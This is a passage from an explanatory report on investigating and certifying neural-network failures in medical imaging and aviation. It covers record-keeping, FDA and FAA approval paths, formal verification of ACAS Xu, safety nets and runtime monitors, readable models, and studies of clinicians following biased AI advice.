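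The order of the checks matters because looking at the saved input first can reveal a fault outside the network. Suppose independent radiologists can see the collapse, which makes a poor image unlikely, and a rerun on the saved input gives 0.30 again. The network could still be working correctly. X-ray files can store brightness in two ways, with high numbers meaning either white or black, and a label in the file specifies which. If an update made the software ignore that label, the network would have received a negative of the X-ray. Engineers who look at the saved input would notice this at once. They could correct the image and rerun it, and if the score rises to 0.84, the fault is in the ordinary code that reads the file.

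If the hospital had kept only the original X-ray, and the maker had since replaced the software with a version that reads the label, the first rerun would give 0.84. The engineers would then be unable to reproduce the failure and might close the case as unexplained. A record of the version number is therefore essential, because updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

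A changed scanner is harder to identify as the cause because one X-ray can't show a trend. Suppose the detector found 88 of the last 100 collapses before the hospital replaced its scanner and 70 of the next 100. Chance would rarely produce such a drop, but the hospital might also have begun to treat patients with smaller collapses. To compare the two periods fairly, an investigator needs the size of each collapse as well as the detector's score, including for patients whose cases led to no complaint. Even strong evidence that the scanner change mattered wouldn't rule out a network error, since the new scanner may have exposed a weakness that the network always had. The investigator could reasonably list both the scanner change and the network's weakness as contributing factors.

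The clinician's part in the failure is the hardest to reconstruct. A log can show that the radiologist opened the X-ray at 16:40 and reported normal lungs at 16:42, but not whether the missing flag made the radiologist less careful. Such an effect is plausible, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following bad advice.

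Most of these records are small. For each X-ray, the detector could log the time, its version, the score, the threshold and the archive's identifier for the image. It could also log a checksum, a short code that would reveal any later change to the file. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that incident reports include similar details, such as the version, the state of the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response and what happened next. They have not tested whether this improves investigations.

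### Are records or explanations the nearer obstacle?

At present, missing records are a more immediate obstacle than the limits of explanation methods. In about a third of the reports that Handley and colleagues reviewed, nobody could tell whether the AI was involved. A better explanation method would not have helped, because heat maps and patching both need the image and the model's weights. HeartFlow traced its false negative to a person, and Medtronic attributed most of its 16 reports to something other than a missed rhythm.

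More records of medical AI failures probably exist than the public evidence suggests, because makers and courts have some that they don't publish. A regulator with the power to demand these records may have less trouble finding the cause of a failure, but they are of little use to a hospital, patient or researcher if the maker won't release them.

If the records show that the X-ray is clear, the software passed it on correctly, and the network gives 0.30 every time, they have ruled out the simpler causes, and the main obstacle is explaining the network's output. Engineers then need experiments with edited images and retraining. Medtronic's one confirmed miss may be such a case. The company's public account does not establish why its network missed that rhythm or whether it would miss the same rhythm in another patient.

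## Can a network be approved without explaining its decisions?

A regulator has to decide whether to approve a network before it enters service, while an investigator needs an explanation only after it has failed. The FDA has cleared many imaging networks without asking their makers to explain individual outputs. The FAA has been slower, but it has agreed with one company on how to show that a small network is acceptable.

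### How did a cruise-level adviser satisfy the FAA?

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, has a function that recommends a cruising level to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function only gives advice, so it has assurance level D. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel the function "wasn't a new capability" and the goal was to test the certification path. Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year.

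According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began with a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings it used for training
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper that applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for equipment. This is an agreement about what evidence will count, which is less than the approval of a product. (One of the three authors who report it works for Collins.)

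The network was an easy case. Level D does not require links to low-level requirements or source code, so the missing trace broke no rule. The pilot can ignore bad advice, and the older algorithm can presumably calculate the right answer for any flight, which gives engineers as many test cases as they want. If the network recommended 31,000 feet where the algorithm gives 37,000, an investigator could measure the error exactly and find which similar flights produce it, but would still not know which training data or design choice caused it.

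Ford told the panel that Collins verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". That is close to what DO-178C requires at level D, but the standard also requires engineers to check the implementation at levels A to C.

The FAA's definitions could also discourage makers from looking for the causes of errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA defines a model's unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside the operational design domain. A bad recommendation inside the domain would then count as "expected error", a statistic that the maker measures in advance. The maker could treat the error as a known limitation and not investigate it, much as a device maker could stop investigating a missed collapse.

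### What does the FDA accept for an X-ray detector?

The FDA clears most AI imaging devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. For software that moves urgent images up a queue, FDA regulation 21 CFR 892.2080 requires a description of the algorithm, a test plan written in advance, and results showing that the software prioritises images effectively. The test images must include enough cases from important patient groups, including those defined by clinically relevant confounders. A chest tube is such a confounder, so a reviewer could ask for separate results for patients without one.

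The FDA cleared HealthPNX, a collapsed-lung detector from the Israeli company Zebra Medical Vision, in 2019. The agency's public summary reports a test on 588 chest X-rays, in which the software detected about 93% of the collapses and correctly found no collapse in about 93% of the other images. The overall detection rate can't show whether the missed collapses have a common cause.

Collins can compare its network with a calculated answer on thousands of new flights, but the maker of an X-ray detector needs X-rays from new patients and radiologists to label them. So the FDA accepts much less evidence for a function whose failure could do far more harm. Its main justification is that a radiologist still reads every X-ray and the software changes only the order in which they are read. This is reasonable as long as the queue stays short and radiologists aren't reassured by the lack of a flag.

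### What can a formal proof establish?

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, not only the inputs somebody chose to test. Much of the research on aircraft networks concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers scored each possible piece of advice in each situation and stored the scores in tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the raw tables as hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the tables.

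Each neuron in these networks outputs its weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger. Once software has settled which neurons are at zero, the rest of the network is a linear formula, and it can find the formula's highest value exactly. A toy network with two neurons shows how this leads to a proof. It turns the distance x to another aircraft, in kilometres, into an alert score:

score = 0.2 × max(0, 8 − x) + 0.1 × max(0, x − 7)

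The requirement is that the score stays below 0.5 whenever the other aircraft is 6 to 10 kilometres away.

| Distance | Neurons above zero | Score | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 km | First | 1.6 − 0.2x | 0.4, at 6 km |
| 7 to 8 km | Both | 0.9 − 0.1x | 0.2, at 7 km |
| 8 to 10 km | Second | 0.1x − 0.7 | 0.3, at 10 km |

These cases cover every distance in the range, so the requirement holds even at distances that nobody tested. If the limit had been 0.35, the software would have returned x = 6 as a counterexample.

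Each of the early ACAS Xu networks had 300 such neurons, which could in principle combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways. A program called Reluplex ruled out most combinations without examining them one by one, and researchers used it to prove ten properties, including that the network gives no alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, puts the total for work on ACAS Xu at about 50. However, Reluplex's running time grows exponentially with network size, and Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large networks.

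A proof connects a written requirement directly to the trained network, which restores one link that the DO-178C chain loses. It doesn't connect the requirement to particular weights, and it covers only properties that somebody thought to write down. Genin and colleagues also list the cumulative effect of many decisions as a difficulty. Each piece of advice could satisfy all 50 properties while the sequence still led to a collision. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues therefore propose a version of the ACAS Xu benchmark in which the network's advice feeds back into the encounter.

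The proof also depends on a good description of the operating conditions. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* explains that engineers usually take the range of each input separately, although aircraft measurements tend to vary together. For a cruise-level adviser, separate ranges for altitude and temperature would include tropical heat at 40,000 feet, and a counterexample found there would be meaningless. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that encloses it, which excludes many impossible combinations.

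None of this is easy to apply to the runway detector, because nobody can write "contains a runway" as a condition on pixel values. Engineers can prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change the network's answer, but they can't prove that the answer was right.

### Can ordinary software contain a network's errors?

Christensen and colleagues work with two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They run the trained networks on every point in the original tables. A smaller table, which they call a safety net, stores each point where a network is wrong. In operation, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed there.

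The networks reproduced 99.65% of the points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. The second system still needed about 800,000 stored exceptions out of some 36 million points, and these took up 99.4% of its 223 megabytes. The paper compares those 223 megabytes with a 4-gigabyte table, but cautions that a full-scale system would be considerably larger, since it could have up to 10,000 times as many states.

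The combined system is described as 100% correct, but this means only that it agrees with the original table at every grid point, and aircraft also encounter conditions between those points. An earlier safety net checked whole regions of the input space, but only at fixed speeds and for one value of the time to closest approach.

With a safety net, an investigator hardly needs to look inside the network. If the system gave bad advice at a grid point, the original table contains the same advice, so the fault must lie in that table or in the data that reached the system. Few other methods trace a fault so clearly. But a safety net requires a complete table of correct answers, and no such table exists for images of runways or lungs.

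Engineers can instead put a conventional monitor around the network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes monitors that check for inputs the network is known to handle poorly and for certain patterns of internal activity. Evans quotes Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation, who wants the aircraft to detect a failed model, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

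A monitor for the runway system might compare the camera-based position with satellite navigation and command the aircraft to climb away if the two differ by more than 50 metres. After an incident, the log could show that the difference was 80 metres and when the monitor intervened. Engineers could trace every line of the monitor's code to a requirement, but they would not know why the network was 80 metres out. The monitor would also not respond to a 40-metre error, and it would not help if a fault affected both sources of position.

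### How much testing would be enough?

Statistical testing starts from the harm that a failure could cause. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a camera system that warns taxiing crews about No Entry signs. Losing the warning is a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the possible causes and arrives at a limit of 2 in 10,000 for the component that contains the network. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them.

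Suppose the component needs six detections in 12 images, and the network misses a sign in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of seven or more would be about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the limit. But a frozen network makes the same error every time it receives the same input, as Pai points out, and 12 images of one dirty sign are very similar. In the worst case, a network that misses the sign in the first image misses it in all 12. The component would then fail for one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

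The tests have to count separate signs in realistic proportions, which takes much more data. The result links a safety target to a measurement of the whole component. It doesn't help explain a particular miss, because a component that fails on one sign in 10,000 still meets its requirement.

### Why do levels A and B remain closed?

The highest safety levels would require an impossible amount of testing. If a component passes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a network meets Pai's limit would therefore take 15,000 signs without a failure. The usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to show.

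For conventional software, authorities accept a strict development process, including the trace from requirements to code, in place of a measured failure rate. A learned network lacks part of that trace, and nobody can measure a failure rate low enough to make up for the missing part.

EASA initially excludes components at levels A and B, and the draft industry standard goes no higher than level C. SAE International and EUROCAE present this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Adding a monitor does not automatically exempt a network from the limit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a network's assurance level to be lowered merely because the network is part of a larger system.

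Some researchers think that small networks could qualify sooner. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that a network cannot be certified for aircraft unless engineers can exhaustively verify that it is safe, so networks for which this is feasible could still be certified. Christensen and colleagues argue that safety nets satisfy several of EASA's verification objectives by construction. Their argument is strong for functions that a table defines completely, but a network is least necessary for these functions because it only saves memory.

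For other functions, nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence a maker should provide, from requirements and data to tests of the integrated system, but leaves open how much each level of criticality requires.

### Is it enough for the last step to be deterministic?

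Landgrebe proposes certifying the systems that contain neural networks instead of trying to explain the networks themselves. Landgrebe argues that a causal explanation has to state how a model's variables interact, but a deep network has millions of interacting terms, and people can only understand models with very few. Networks also tend to imitate things that science can't model causally, such as how people recognise images. On this view, explainability methods give at best an interpretation rather than a causal explanation.

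Landgrebe proposes instead a chain of steps. Some may be neural networks, but the last relies on knowledge that engineers can state exactly, such as logical rules or laws of physics. One example is a program that answers an electricity company's customers. Its early steps translate a customer's sentence into logical formulas. A theorem prover then works out whether the formulas amount to a known request, such as cancelling a contract, and a rules engine carries out the request. If the program can't translate the sentence, it passes the message to a person. Landgrebe concludes that even with some statistical components, "the result will still be deterministic, testable, and reliable".

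The approach is weak because it depends on the translations being correct, a condition that Landgrebe states later. Suppose a customer writes "I no longer want to cancel my contract", and the first step translates this as a request to cancel. The formula is valid and the prover makes no errors, but the rules engine ends the contract, and every run gives the same wrong result. The final steps can reject a translation that makes no sense, but they cannot detect one that is plausible and false.

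The landing system has the same structure, since a network finds the runway corners and ordinary geometry then calculates the aircraft's position from them. If the network marks the corners of a taxiway instead, the geometry will produce a precise position relative to the taxiway. In the Tempe crash, the later stages of the car's system likewise acted on object classes that were wrong but possible.

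A deterministic step can catch such errors if it has independent information. Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide, the taxiway is 22.5 metres wide, and the aircraft is 2 kilometres away. If the taxiway is mistaken for the runway, the calculated distance will be about 4 kilometres, because the taxiway is half as wide. Comparing that distance with the satellite navigation position would immediately reveal the mistake. This is the best defence of Landgrebe's proposal, but a deterministic final step without a second source of information would let the error through.

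Landgrebe's claim that networks cannot be explained also relies on a stricter standard of explanation than accident investigation requires. Nobody has a complete causal account of a large network, but investigators can still experiment with a failed detector's input to establish what made it fail on that occasion.

### Should makers use readable models instead?

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also rejects post-hoc explanation but concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions …* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be equivalent to the model and people could use it instead. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or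 blood pressure.

One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that can use more than 100 pieces of information. If the model makes a mistake, a reader can identify the responsible rule in seconds. A manufacturer could also link each rule to a requirement, as in conventional code. The reader would still need the training records to find out why training produced those rules.

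This is a serious challenge to the cruise-level adviser, whose inputs are presumably meaningful numbers such as weight and wind. The argument is weaker for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and colleagues have developed networks that justify an answer by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. For example, such a network might identify a bird's species because the bird's head resembles one in a training picture. People can read this comparison, but the similarity behind it still comes from the same kind of opaque calculation. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary image compression could greatly change the similarities such a network calculates, even when people could hardly see a difference in the picture.

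Rudin's best answer is to make the model's intermediate steps readable. A breast-cancer model from the same research group first classifies the edge of a lump, for instance as smooth or spiky, and then uses that classification to estimate whether the lump is malignant. A radiologist can check the first step against the image. If the model called a spiky edge smooth, investigators know where the error began, although they still have to explain why the model misread the edge.

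### Does validation matter more than explanation?

Philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium's effect on mood. Theories about how treatments work have often been wrong. London therefore considers it more important to verify a system's accuracy for a specific task and restrict its use to that task than to explain its decisions.

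Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map can show where a network found something important, but not what was important about that place. Doctors tend to assume that the network saw what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation on many different groups of patients instead, though they still see a use for explanation methods when developers look for faults or audit a system as a whole.

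The comparison with drugs is imperfect because an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a detector's input changes with the scanner, the image-preparation software and the patients. Validation can also miss a flaw such as reliance on chest tubes if the test images share the pattern that caused it. London could reply that this calls for better validation, with separate results for patients without tubes, and that a heat map might not have revealed the problem either. That reply is convincing for approval but less so after a death, when the manufacturer is expected under US law to evaluate the cause of the event, which can't be determined from average accuracy.

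The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that the way an AI system produces its outputs must be open to scrutiny if the system fails. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and says that the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of understanding. The American trade association AIA also asks for equal treatment, but it argues that AI should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. It wants regulators to judge AI's role in the overall system instead of regulating the model itself.

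Under DO-178C, conventional software at level D needs no trace down to the code either, so the pilots' principle of equal standards gives no reason to reject the Collins network. At levels A to C, a network without that trace would be exempt from a requirement that conventional software must meet. The industry's best reply is that the trace was always a means to safety and that other evidence can serve the same end. Performance tests and monitors may be enough at level C. The pilots have the stronger case where a failure would be catastrophic, because sufficient evidence of that kind does not yet exist for networks that process camera images.

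### Do explanations help clinicians resist bad advice?

Many proposals for approving AI rely on a person who can overrule it, and explanations are supposed to help that person notice mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), which Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, tested this in a randomised study of 457 clinicians. The clinicians used descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

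Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it as follows:

| AI predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm. These heat maps often marked areas with little relevance to the diagnosis, which could have served as a warning. About two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might improve the result. The participants also worked through written cases online, without a patient to examine.

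Later studies are little more encouraging. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays, explained either by highlighting the relevant area or by showing a similar image from an earlier case. When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with highlighted areas and 85.3% accurate with similar cases. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. The study compared only the two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show whether either was better than none. In a 2024 study of melanoma diagnosis with 116 dermatologists, Chanda and colleagues found that explanations raised the doctors' confidence and their trust in the AI but did not improve their accuracy more than the AI's predictions alone did.

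A device maker should therefore not count an on-screen heat map as a risk control unless it has tested whether clinicians catch more errors with it. The same doubt applies to the US exemption for decision-support software, which assumes that doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation won't rely primarily on the software.
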